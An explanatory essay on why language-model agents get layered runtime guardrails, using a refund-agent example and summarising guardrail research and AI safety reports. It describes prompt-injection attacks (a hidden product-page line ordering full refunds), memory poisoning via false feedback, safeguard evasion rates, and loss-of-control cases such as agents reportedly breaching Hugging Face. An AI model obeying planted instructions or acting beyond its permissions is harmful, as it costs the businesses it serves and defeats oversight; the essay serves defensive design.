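# Why language-model agents are given layered runtime guardrails: harmful content, unintended behaviour and other external qualities

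## What runtime guardrails are and what an external quality is

A runtime guardrail is a mechanism that checks what an AI agent reads, plans, does or writes while the agent is running, and can intervene. Developers add guardrails because an agent works with little supervision, can behave differently from one run to the next, and can change things outside the conversation. A guardrail might block a message, remove a line from it, or hold a payment until a staff member reviews it.

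A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Language models are the foundation models that work with text. In a chatbot, the model answers what the user writes, and the user takes any action that follows. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Layered Runtime Guardrails for Designing Foundation Model-Based Agents* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as a system built around a foundation model, which works with other AI components and ordinary software to perform tasks autonomously. The user supplies a goal and the model breaks it into steps. The software around the model carries out each step by calling a tool, such as a database or a payment system, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Agents can also keep a memory of earlier work. The steps of a long plan depend on one another, and according to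 *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a slight deviation in a few of them can significantly affect whether the whole task succeeds.

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can read account records, write to customers and issue refunds. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up her order and the returns policy, makes a short plan (confirm the purchase, check the date, refund, reply), calls the payment system, and tells her the money is on its way. A chatbot running on the same model could only have explained how to claim, but the agent has moved £40 out of the shop's account. If it misread the date, the shop may have paid a refund it didn't owe.

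### Where the checks sit

The kettle complaint passes through five points at which the shop could put a check.

| Point | What the check reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message | Block a demand for someone else's account details; remove a card number before the model receives it |
| Retrieved data | The order record, the returns policy, product pages | Cut out a line that gives the agent orders; flag a page from an unknown source |
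| Plan | The list of steps | Send back a plan that refunds before it confirms the purchase; ask a person about an unusual one |
| Tool call | The refund instruction: account, order, amount | Block a refund larger than the purchase; ask a person to approve anything above £200 |
| Reply | The message to the customer | Block an insult; remove another customer's address |

Shamsujjoha and colleagues count sixteen guardrail actions. Besides blocking, modifying, flagging and asking a person, these include retrying a failed step, limiting the rate of requests and keeping a log. Some are guardrails only in a loose sense. For example, sending the same prompt several times and keeping the best answer improves the service more than it guards against anything. They also map the actions to the parts of an agent, and they list human intervention for plans, actions and final results but not for prompts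 or outside data. Flagging partly fills this gap, because a flag is usually meant for a person to read. In their example, the system flags an unusual transaction for human review.

A check can be a fixed rule or a trained model. The £200 limit is a fixed rule, and anyone at the shop can read it and predict what it will do. But fixed rules struggle with cases their writers did not foresee, and no list of forbidden words will catch every insult. The check on the reply would therefore more likely use a trained classifier, which copes better with new phrasings but needs data and computing power.

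A layer is one or more guardrails at a single point in the agent's operation. Defence in depth means putting guardrails at several points, in the hope that a later layer will stop what an earlier one lets through.

Safety training changes the model before release so that it is less likely to write an insult or propose a bad refund. A runtime check acts on a particular message or payment without changing the model.

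### Guardrails as a design pattern

Software architects record solutions that have worked before as design patterns. Liu and colleagues use "pattern" to mean a reusable solution to a problem that comes up often in a given context. Their catalogue describes eighteen patterns for agents, using the same template for each. Every entry gives the context, the problem, the "forces" (the competing demands that make the problem hard), the solution, and its good and bad consequences, and names products or research systems that use the pattern.

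The guardrail entry starts from an agent whose foundation model receives a query each time a user sets a goal. The problem is to keep hostile input from swaying the model and to keep the model from sending harmful or undesirable output to users or other components. Output to other components matters for the shop because a payment system will carry out a wrong instruction.

Three demands follow: robustness, safety, and alignment with the standards of the industry and the organisation. Robustness matters because hostile text can affect the model's memory and all its later reasoning. Safety matters because a model can hallucinate, that is, produce false statements with no basis in its data, and such output can offend a customer or disrupt another tool. For the shop, the standards would include its own refund policy. The solution is a layer that sits between the foundation model and everything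 else and verifies the model's inputs and outputs. Known uses include NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for keeping dialogue on course, and Llama Guard, a model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise risky content in prompts and outputs.

All three demands in the entry favour more checking. The entry mentions competing considerations only among the drawbacks: the resources needed to collect data and run the checks in real time, and the difficulty of explaining what a complicated guardrail did. An architect who read only the demands would conclude that more guardrails are always better.

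This kind of guardrail need not reject a whole message because part of it is sensitive. The catalogue and the online version of the entry, CSIRO's *Multimodal Guardrails*, both give the example of personal information, which should be treated with care or removed. The shop could delete a card number from a complaint and still answer it.

The pattern places the guardrail layer at the edge of the model. Shamsujjoha and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for agents, because most existing guardrails check the model's inputs and outputs but miss the tools and data sources around it. In the refund example, a check at the model's edge receives the instruction "refund £400", but without the order record it cannot compare that amount with the £40 the kettle cost. The second work refines the first but does not independently confirm it, because the two share authors at CSIRO, Australia's national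 research agency.

### External and internal quality

An external quality is a property of the whole agent system that matters to users and other affected people and gives a reason for adding guardrails. Shamsujjoha and colleagues name eight, including accuracy, privacy, cost and performance. An internal quality is a property of the guardrail itself, such as portability (whether the shop could move the same check to a different model) or interpretability (whether staff can see why it held a refund).

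Accuracy is on both the list of external qualities and the list of internal ones. As an external quality, it means that what the agent tells customers is true, while as an internal quality it means that the guardrail stops the right things. A shop could have an accurate agent with an inaccurate guardrail, or the other way round.

Software engineers used the term "external quality" in another sense well before there were language-model agents. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, jointly set out the older sense in a series called *Software engineering — Product quality*. Its first part, ISO/IEC (2001), described six characteristics that software shows externally when it runs as part of a computer system, and that result from attributes inside the software. A companion technical report, ISO/IEC (2003), separated three kinds of metrics. Internal metrics measure the software itself,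 external metrics measure the behaviour of the system that includes it, and quality-in-use metrics measure the effects of using it in a particular setting. At the shop, counting faults in the refund code would be an internal measurement, running the agent on 500 test complaints and counting wrong refunds would be an external one, and checking whether real customers got their money back would measure quality in use.

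ISO and IEC have since replaced the series but kept the distinction, though some of the terms have changed. A draft standard on measuring product quality (ISO/IEC, 2026) uses the terms "inherent" and "behavioural" measures, with behavioural measures applying to running software. A draft vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2026) keeps the term "external property" and includes anyone a system affects among its stakeholders, whether or not they use it. The vocabulary does not cover AI-related quality.

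In the ISO sense, engineers measure external quality by running the system and observing its behaviour. In guardrail research, external qualities are the reasons architects build guardrails. The two senses often overlap, since a count of wrong refunds made by a running agent is a good argument for adding a check on refunds. They differ in what "internal" refers to. ISO and IEC treat internal and external quality as belonging to the same product, with internal quality producing external quality. In guardrail research, the external qualities belong to the agent and the internal ones to the guardrail, which is only a part of the agent.

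Some properties that ISO measures externally therefore count as internal in guardrail research. Shamsujjoha and colleagues class portability as internal, but the 2003 report has a chapter of external metrics for it. An ISO engineer would call the share of bad refunds that a guardrail lets through an external measurement, because obtaining it requires running the guardrail, while a guardrail researcher would call it an internal quality. Many of the harms that guardrail research lists under external qualities, such as a customer losing money or having their address leaked, are closer to what ISO and IEC call quality in use.

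### Harmful content and unintended behaviour

Suppose the agent answers the kettle complaint by calling the customer a liar and a thief. That reply is harmful content, meaning text, images or code that injures someone, or helps someone cause injury, as a stated policy defines it. Now suppose the agent instead refunds £400 for the £40 kettle and writes a courteous note confirming it. The note contains no harmful content, but the refund is unintended behaviour, meaning an action or effect that the people responsible for the agent did not ask for and would not have authorised.

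A check on the reply would catch the insult but pass the note, so an agent can pass every test for offensive language and still lose the shop a good deal of money. A check on the tool call would catch the refund but miss the insult, because the agent made no tool call in that case.

Both definitions depend on somebody's decision. Shamsujjoha and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a chatbot for her own account balance, and a guardrail that replaces the figure with advice to look in the secure app. The balance harms nobody by itself, but the guardrail withholds it because of the firm's policy. Likewise, only someone with authority can make an action "authorised". Liu and colleagues note that "agent" can mean an AI that acts on behalf of somebody else or one that takes an active part in pursuing a goal, and they use the second meaning. The first also matters for refunds, because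 the money belongs to the shop and only the shop can decide how much the agent may give away.

Some cases involve both harmful content and unintended behaviour. If the agent emails one customer the home address of another, the text is harmful and nobody authorised the agent to send it.

The causes also vary, and each can lead to either result. A malicious user may goad the agent into abuse, as happened with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft shut down after users manipulated it into producing offensive content. The same user might pose as a manager and demand a refund. With planted instructions, the customer may be innocent. Someone hides a line in a product page or order note telling the agent to refund every purchase in full, and the agent reads it during its ordinary work. If the line gets into the agent's memory, it can affect later customers.

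The model can also make mistakes when no one is attacking it. It may invent a returns policy or read 4 as 40. Liu and colleagues add that users are partly to blame for some errors because they give unclear instructions. For example, if a customer with two open orders writes "refund my order", the agent has to guess which one they mean.

Which of the earlier checks could work depends on the cause. A check on the request might catch the false manager, but it never receives the planted line, which only a check on the retrieved data could remove. Neither would catch an arithmetic slip. A rule that compares the refund with the price on the order record stops the £400 payment whatever its cause, which makes the tool call an attractive place for a check. But the rule would not stop a customer who falsely claims that a working kettle is broken, because the £40 requested would match the price.

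### Misses and false alarms

A guardrail can fail by letting a bad case through or by stopping a good one. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly stops or flags:

miss rate = harmful cases let through ÷ all harmful cases

false-alarm rate = harmless cases stopped or flagged ÷ all harmless cases

"Harmful" here covers improper actions as well as harmful text. The miss rate is a share of harmful cases and the false-alarm rate is a share of harmless ones, so the two are easy to misread when harmful cases are rare. If the shop's agent attempts 10,000 refunds in a month, 100 of them improper, a guardrail with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate lets 10 improper refunds through. It holds the other 90, plus 198 of the 9,900 proper ones. Staff then have 288 refunds to review, more than two thirds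 of which are proper. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any check for a rare event.

The shop can usually lower one rate by raising the other. A £20 limit for human approval would catch more improper refunds than a £200 limit, but would also keep many more honest customers waiting. A guardrail that blocked every refund would have a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate alone is not enough to judge a guardrail.

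Checking also takes time and money, even when it makes no mistakes. In *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compare letting the model respond automatically with having a verifier, human or AI, check the response first. They favour the verifier where accuracy and trustworthiness are critical, and automatic responses with periodic checks where speed and cost matter more. One agent may need both. The shop could check every refund before paying it, and review a weekly sample of the agent's answers about delivery dates.

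## What the systematic review of guardrail research found

The eight external qualities come from a systematic literature review by Md Shamsujjoha, Qinghua Lu, Dehai Zhao and Liming Zhu of Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm. In a systematic review, researchers set their search terms and selection rules in advance, so readers can see how they chose the papers.

The first version of the review, *Towards AI-Safety-by-Design* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), appeared in August 2024. It covered the reasons developers adopt runtime guardrails for all kinds of systems built on foundation models. In November 2024 the authors narrowed the review to agents and examined which external qualities call for guardrails in several layers. They revised the review, now titled *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), again in January 2025 and presented it that April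 at ICSA, a software architecture conference, in Odense, Denmark.

### How the authors chose their papers

The systematic review started with 1,733 papers from four databases. The researchers removed 108 duplicates, editorials and keynotes, then read the titles, abstracts and conclusions of the rest and skimmed the other parts. They rejected 1,524 papers under their exclusion rules and then 80 more that failed the inclusion rules, which left 21. A hand search found another 189 candidates, of which 15 passed the same rules. After cross-checking the combined 36, the researchers kept 32.

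The hand search supplied 15 of the final 36 papers, from a pool about a ninth the size of the database results. The database query probably missed a fair amount of relevant work, and a different hand search might have found other papers.

The search query combined terms for foundation models with terms for guardrails. In the August version, the foundation-model terms ranged from "large language model" to "conversational AI" and did not include "agent". The counts stayed the same when the authors refocused the review on agents in November, so its evidence about agents appears to come from papers they had already gathered on foundation-model systems in general. This may be why so many of the examples are chatbots.

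The exclusion rules also shaped the result. One removed discussion papers that offered neither empirical evidence nor a concrete solution related to guardrails, and another removed AI studies with no direct bearing on guardrails. These rules are sensible for a review of guardrail design, but they would exclude any paper that measured how often agents go wrong without discussing guardrails. Papers that proposed a guardrail could be included, and these would normally begin by explaining why people need one.

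The authors scored each paper from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including a clear method and practical usefulness, and dropped any paper that averaged below 2. They later restored some excluded papers that were closely related to those they had kept, to avoid losing important data.

The review found a considerable amount of guardrail work in the grey literature, meaning material published outside journals and academic conferences, but excluded it because it often lacks peer review. It probably missed some guardrails as a result, since firms that run AI systems describe many of theirs on their own websites. The exclusion was also not strict, since the review cites OpenAI's website and a Forbes news story for some of its examples, and many of the research works in its reference list are preprints, which also lack peer review.

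### The eight external qualities

For each quality, Shamsujjoha and colleagues describe a failure and one way guardrails can help. They explained accuracy, privacy, security, safety, fairness and intellectual property in August, and added cost and performance in November.

Accuracy covers hallucination, misinformation (false information spread unintentionally) and disinformation (false information spread to deceive). Guardrails for accuracy are meant to detect and filter out claims that are probably wrong. The review gives the example of OpenAI labelling AI-generated content so that deepfakes do not mislead American voters. Such a label can show voters where a picture came from, but it does not correct a false caption.

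The main privacy failure is leakage. A model trained on private conversations might reproduce somebody's name, address or bank details, or reveal enough for others to infer them. The review describes a real case at Samsung, where employees put proprietary information into ChatGPT in April and May 2023 and the company then banned the tool. Samsung needed a check on requests before they left the company, because a check on the chatbot's replies would have come after the information had already been shared.

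The review lists Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into posting abuse, under security because the cause was an attack, although the public saw harmful content. Tay dates from 2016, several years before the kind of system the review covers, so it is more useful as an example of a type of attack than as evidence of how vulnerable current agents are. The security entry also covers hackers who alter data to produce wrong decisions, queries that extract secrets, and outside providers who misuse data they are legally allowed to see. A guardrail in a financial system could detect an unusual pattern of transactions and temporarily suspend them.

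The safety entry is mostly about output that is offensive, inappropriate or wrong. Its examples are medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where a wrong output can injure someone, and a mental health support assistant, where guardrails should keep the replies benign and avoid distressing the user. In each case the guardrail detects the bad output and filters or corrects it in real time.

As an example of unfairness, the review describes a model that screens job applications and favours candidates from certain demographic groups, cultures or languages. It proposes that guardrails analyse the model's decisions and correct bias "through model parameter adjustments". Adjusting parameters changes the model, so this is closer to retraining than to a runtime check. A runtime check could examine each decision as it was made, but bias against one group usually shows only across many applicants,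 so the check would have to keep records and compare them.

The intellectual property entry covers people who copy or distribute the system's output without attribution or a licence. Guardrails can add watermarks, fingerprints or labels, which help an owner prove where a text or image came from but do little to prevent copying.

Cost and performance differ from the other six because a guardrail can easily make them worse. Every check uses some time and computing power. Some guardrails can still help. In the January version, Shamsujjoha and colleagues describe one that halts a long-running process so that the user gets a timely answer, and they mention limits on computing power and memory. The August version's list of guardrail actions includes a cap on the number of calls one user can make. An architect who gives cost as a reason for adding a guardrail would have to show that it saves more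 than it uses.

### Where harmful content and unintended behaviour fall

In the August version, Shamsujjoha and colleagues name bias, harmful content and unintended behaviour as the main problems guardrails are meant to reduce. Of these, only bias has its own corresponding quality, fairness.

The review covers harmful content, including offensive and dangerous outputs, mainly under safety. It puts the chatbot Tay's abusive output under security, because users provoked it, and harmful stereotypes under fairness. A shop that wanted to keep its agent from insulting customers would still find most of the relevant discussion under safety.

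The review has no entry for unintended behaviour. For example, the agent that refunds £400 for a £40 kettle doesn't fit the accuracy entry, which is about false statements, because its note to the customer confirming a £400 refund is true. The security entry would apply if someone had tricked the agent, but not if it had misread a number. The safety entry comes closest because it includes a self-driving car, which acts on its outputs, but the rest of the entry is about content. The same wrong payment could therefore belong to any of the three qualities, or fit none of them well, depending on how it happened.

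The review does cover unintended behaviour in its design half, which lists the parts of an agent that a guardrail can check. A guardrail on goals should keep the agent from departing from what the person intended, and a guardrail on plans should make sure that the steps serve the person's goal. The review therefore treats unintended behaviour as a matter of where to put a guardrail, not as a quality that gives the reason for having one. A team that used the eight qualities as a checklist could complete it and never ask what its agent might do without permission.

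### One list of fourteen

In the January 2025 version, Shamsujjoha and colleagues replace the division between external and internal qualities with a single list of fourteen. Seven of these describe the guardrail itself: generalisability, customisability, adaptability, traceability, portability, interoperability and interpretability. Compliance, which means keeping to laws and industry standards, returns to the list after being among the seven reasons for guardrails in the August version and absent from the November one. The August version gave the example of a financial firm whose guardrails monitor transactions and flag any that depart from its procedures.

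The eight external qualities of November and compliance make nine items, but there are only seven guardrail properties, so at least two of the nine must have lost their separate entries.

A single list has some practical appeal because an architect must eventually attend to all of these properties. The review's proposed architecture also uses quality as one of three dimensions, alongside the stage of the agent's work (prompt, intermediate result or final result) and the part of the agent being protected, such as its memory or tools. An architect can combine the dimensions to describe a layer, such as a privacy guardrail for prompts or a security guardrail for tools.

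This works for privacy and security, but half of the list does not fit. No one would build a portability guardrail for prompts, though the shop might want its privacy guardrail to be portable.

Merging the two earlier lists causes the most trouble with accuracy, which meant the agent's truthfulness on one list and the guardrail's correctness on the other. In the review's example, a bank customer asks for her balance. The agent is accurate in the first sense because it has the correct figure, and the guardrail is accurate in the second sense when it follows the bank's policy and withholds that figure from her.

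If a shop's contract required "95% accuracy", that could mean either that 95 of every 100 statements the agent makes are true, or that the guardrail decides correctly in 95 of every 100 cases. If only 5 refunds in 100 are improper, a guardrail that never stops anything would meet the second standard.

Even in August, the meanings were not fully separate. The entry on guardrail accuracy includes both "functional accuracy", which is about false positives and false negatives, and "predictive accuracy", which is about whether the chatbot understands a question and answers it correctly. Predictive accuracy is a quality of the agent. The two-list arrangement at least let architects separate the two, and the November lists are easier to use for anyone who wants to know why an agent needs guardrails.

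### Reasons without frequencies

The review is good evidence of the reasons researchers give for guardrails. It does not measure how often agents leak data, insult people or make bad payments, or estimate how much any guardrail reduces these harms. In the August version, Shamsujjoha and colleagues cite works under each quality but do not count how many of the 32 papers give it as a reason, so a reader cannot tell, for example, whether researchers worry more about privacy or intellectual property.

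The proposed architecture has weaker support than the list of reasons. Shamsujjoha and colleagues derived it from gaps and recommendations in the papers they reviewed, and they say that testing it in operation was beyond the scope of their work. They planned to build guardrail services for a scientific agent platform later. They partly inferred the table that matches guardrail actions to parts of an agent, and they present it as illustrative. Between August and January they also reduced the number of actions from sixteen to thirteen, removing setting priorities, limiting request rates, simulation and logging, and adding evaluation.

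The authors also had experts comment on the taxonomy, and acknowledge that this could bias the results towards the needs of people with long experience in AI and software engineering. A customer, for example, might have ranked the qualities differently or named one that is missing. The authors add that healthcare and financial organisations may need specific adaptations, and that some findings may date quickly because agents are changing fast.

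### Which qualities one team chose

Three of the four reviewers later worked on *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a method for evaluating an agent's architecture and tries it on a real product, Luna. Luna is a copilot that gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references to the tax office's legal database.

The method starts from a catalogue of eleven qualities: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability. Efficiency covers cost and performance, since its measures are response time and cost. The catalogue does not include intellectual property. Each quality has a scenario in a standard form, which gives the source of an event, the event, the setting, the part of the agent it affects, the response and a measure of that response. The authors included a scenario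 only if the situation had occurred in a deployment, which is a stricter test than appearing in the literature.

This catalogue covers unintended behaviour in its safety scenario, which begins with any event that could make the agent behave "in an unintended or harmful way". The responses include refusing an unsafe goal, halting an operation and alerting a person. The scenario would cover a £400 refund whether a trick or a misread number caused it.

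Luna's architects, developers and product managers then worked with the analysts to pick the seven qualities that mattered most for their product and set a target for each.

| Quality | Priority | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High | At least 95% accuracy in giving relevant responses; 95% correct references |
| Transparency | High | At least 95% of users understand the explanation; at least 95% of references correct |
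| Contestability | High | Review and resolve every contested case within 48 hours |
| Privacy | High | Filter 99% of sensitive data |
| Adaptability | Medium | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update |
| Efficiency | Medium | Answer a repeated query in under one second |
| Observability | Medium | Log every query, response and piece of feedback |

Lu and colleagues present these as requirements and do not report any results for them. The privacy target allows a miss rate of 1% but sets no limit on false alarms, even though a filter that removes too much could delete figures needed for a tax calculation.

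Of the seven, privacy led most directly to new guardrails. Luna already had a component that removed private information from the user's prompt. During the evaluation, the analysts noticed that sensitive information could also appear in the inputs and outputs of other components, so they added guardrails across all of them. This is a small example of an external quality justifying several layers, and it supports the review's criticism that most guardrails check only the model's inputs and outputs.

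Accuracy had the same high priority but led mostly to changes other than guardrails. The team split long tax rulings into separate questions to reduce irrelevant text in search results, and added a component that reorders the results by relevance. Even a very important external quality can be better served by good search than by another guardrail. The team turned down some improvements because of cost. For example, they collect new rulings weekly instead of daily, and they decided against sending several versions of each prompt to the model.

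The team left out security, fairness, availability and safety, explaining only that they selected the qualities directly relevant to Luna's operational risks and design priorities. They may have left out safety because Luna recommends and a tax professional decides, so a bad recommendation has to get past a trained person before it does harm, whereas the shop's agent pays the refund itself.

Leaving out security is harder to justify. Luna handles clients' personal data, and filtering that data only partly protects against someone who breaks in. The new design also has a memory that learns from users' feedback. The adaptability target sets how often valid feedback should lead to a correct update, but none of the seven scenarios covers a user who deliberately submits false corrections, which could alter the advice that other people receive later. The team would most naturally have considered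 this risk under the catalogue's security scenario, which includes malicious attacks.

This is one case, and two of the paper's nine authors work at Empathetic AI, the company that makes Luna. They were well placed to know which risks the company worried about but less likely to notice those it had overlooked.

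## How responsible AI and AI safety documents describe the harms

Luna's team chose its seven qualities from a catalogue, but an organisation that deploys an agent may also have to comply with laws, standards and official guidance. Responsible AI documents turn principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability into duties for the people who build and run AI systems. AI safety documents are about preventing serious harm from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

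Responsible AI and AI safety documents show what their writers require or fear, but they are weak evidence about whether guardrails work. A law on human oversight, for example, doesn't show how many bad refunds a human overseer would catch. Many of the rules are also too new to have a track record. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it is too early to assess in detail how the latest laws will affect companies' practices or the harm itself.

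### Duties in the responsible AI documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Most of these resemble qualities in the guardrail review. NIST adds accountability and explainability, but does not list intellectual property, cost or performance separately. It counts harm to organisations as well as to people, so a shop that refunds £400 for a £40 kettle has been harmed in NIST's sense.

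In 2023 ISO and IEC added a quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, to their work on product quality. Its additions include robustness, transparency and "intervenability", the degree to which an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. A guardrail that holds a payment for a manager makes the shop's agent more intervenable. But a quality model only gives people terms for specifying and measuring a product, so it doesn't oblige the supplier to provide an intervenable agent, though the supplier's contract with the shop may.

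The EU AI Act is a binding law that entered into force in 2024. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. The provider, usually the firm that develops the system, must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It must also design the system to stay accurate, robust and secure, and to let people oversee it, override its output and stop it. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Public authorities supervise both and can fine them.

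The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028. The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. This ban concerns harmful content, so a firm that runs an image generator could meet part of it by checking prompts and outputs. The duties on oversight and robustness are more relevant to unintended behaviour.

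The kettle shop would probably not face the high-risk duties even after 2027, since retail refunds are not among the listed uses. Customers would still have to know they were dealing with an AI. The underlying model's supplier could have more duties than the shop, because the Act has separate rules on transparency, copyright and safety for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet those rules, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, risk reduction, information security and reports of serious incidents. The supplier would not learn the shop's refund limit from any of these measures.

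Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and announced an updated version on 20 May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and bounding risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to take responsibility. Runtime guardrails belong mainly with the technical controls. The shop would decide which accounts the agent may touch at an earlier stage, when it bounds the risk.

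Compliance with the Singapore framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and that the framework also covers agents from outside suppliers. For example, a Singaporean shop that bought its refund agent from a supplier would still be legally accountable for the refunds the agent made.

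Fintech News Singapore reports that the Singapore authority also names "unauthorised actions" as a risk of agents that process transactions or make payments. This is close to the unintended behaviour for which the guardrail review had no entry. The authority also names automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. For example, a manager who has approved 300 sound refunds may approve the next one without reading it.

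Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), from the National AI Centre, covers AI in general. It recommends that organisations decide who is accountable, understand the impacts, manage the risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep human control. Australia's earlier *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) called ten similar organisational practices "guardrails", so a firm that has adopted them may have no runtime guardrails in the sense used here.

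### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Responsible AI documents mostly start from the duties that one party owes another, while AI safety documents tend to start from how serious harm could come about. The broadest of the AI safety documents is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it creates no duties.

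Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on employment. Runtime guardrails mainly concern the first two. Malicious use includes scams, sexual imagery made without consent, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Much of it involves harmful content, though an agent that carries out a cyberattack does harm through its actions.

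Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, where a system does not work as its developer or user intended. Documented cases include a chatbot that cited a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers, and an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier than systems that only produce text, because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm. They treat planted instructions separately, as deliberate attacks that cause a system to fail. The £400 refund would be a malfunction if the agent had misread a number, but the result of an attack if somebody had hidden an instruction in a product page.

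The 2026 report also classes loss of control as a malfunction. In these scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that provides the opportunity. The setting includes how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. The report's examples of permissions include starting financial transactions, which the shop's agent is allowed to do. But a customer-service chatbot lacks the access to cloud infrastructure that would help a system copy itself.

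The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a looser definition of loss of control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the term covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The loss need not be permanent or very damaging.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, based on evidence published before December 2025. In September the UN panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present that summer, when OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The two conclusions appear to differ partly because of the new incident and partly because the panel uses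 a broader definition. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two documents are not fully independent.

### Safeguards and research priorities

The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, gives two aims for technical safeguards: preventing misuse, and preventing malfunctions or limiting the damage. It describes layers that run from training through deployment to monitoring after release, with society's ability to recover as a final layer, but recommends no particular product. "Layer" is broader here than a check at one point in an agent's work, so all the runtime guardrails on the shop's agent would fit within the deployment layer.

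The update reports that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure comes from developers' reports of tests that used planted instructions and similar attacks on newly released models. Because the update presents it secondhand, the strength of the evidence depends on the original experiments.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, sets out what researchers should work on next. For agents, the priorities include confining them to controlled environments, defending them against planted instructions, and monitoring them in real time with the ability to intervene. For loss of control, researchers need tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to verify AI systems that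 supervise other AI systems. Such verification matters for guardrails because a check that uses a language model must also be trustworthy.

A companion report to the Consensus gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They are least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Several of them would fit in NIST's framework. The evidence for them varies, and Casper and Mindermann say work on groups of interacting agents and on agents' supply chains is still at the research stage.

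### Why severity and irreversibility weigh more

Suppose a firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a £100,000 loss, which is an expected loss of £1,000. If it also has a 0.001% chance of causing a £1 billion disaster, that adds an expected loss of £10,000, ten times as much. These figures are invented, and in practice nobody has the data to tell a 0.001% chance from one ten times smaller. The comparison still shows why AI safety researchers can spend so much effort on an event that has never happened.

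Irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution. A shop can correct a wrong refund, apologise, and change the rule before the next refund. Many responsible AI duties depend on this kind of correction, in which a person complains, somebody reviews the decision, and the organisation puts it right. If the harm is permanent, or people can no longer stop the system that caused it, these steps don't help, and prevention has to work the first time.

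Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is more serious if the worst outcomes are plausible, which experts dispute. Some think human extinction is a real possibility, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They mostly disagree about future capabilities, how the systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. A reader who agrees with the sceptics on all three has much less reason to prioritise rare disasters over common harms.

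Developers' own rules reflect the concern with severity. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks from their most capable models. Many commitments take an if-then form. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The table gives the top thresholds of five frameworks in their 2025 versions, as Bengio and colleagues summarise them.

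| Developer | Risks covered | Top threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Critical: could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Halt development until safeguards and security meet the Critical standard |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Critical | Stop development |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Could cause significant harm to the public if misused | No public release without appropriate mitigations |
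| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | Level 5 of 5 | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |
| Cohere | Malicious use; harm in ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination or insecure code | Very high likelihood and severity in context | Extra mitigations fitted to the system and its use |

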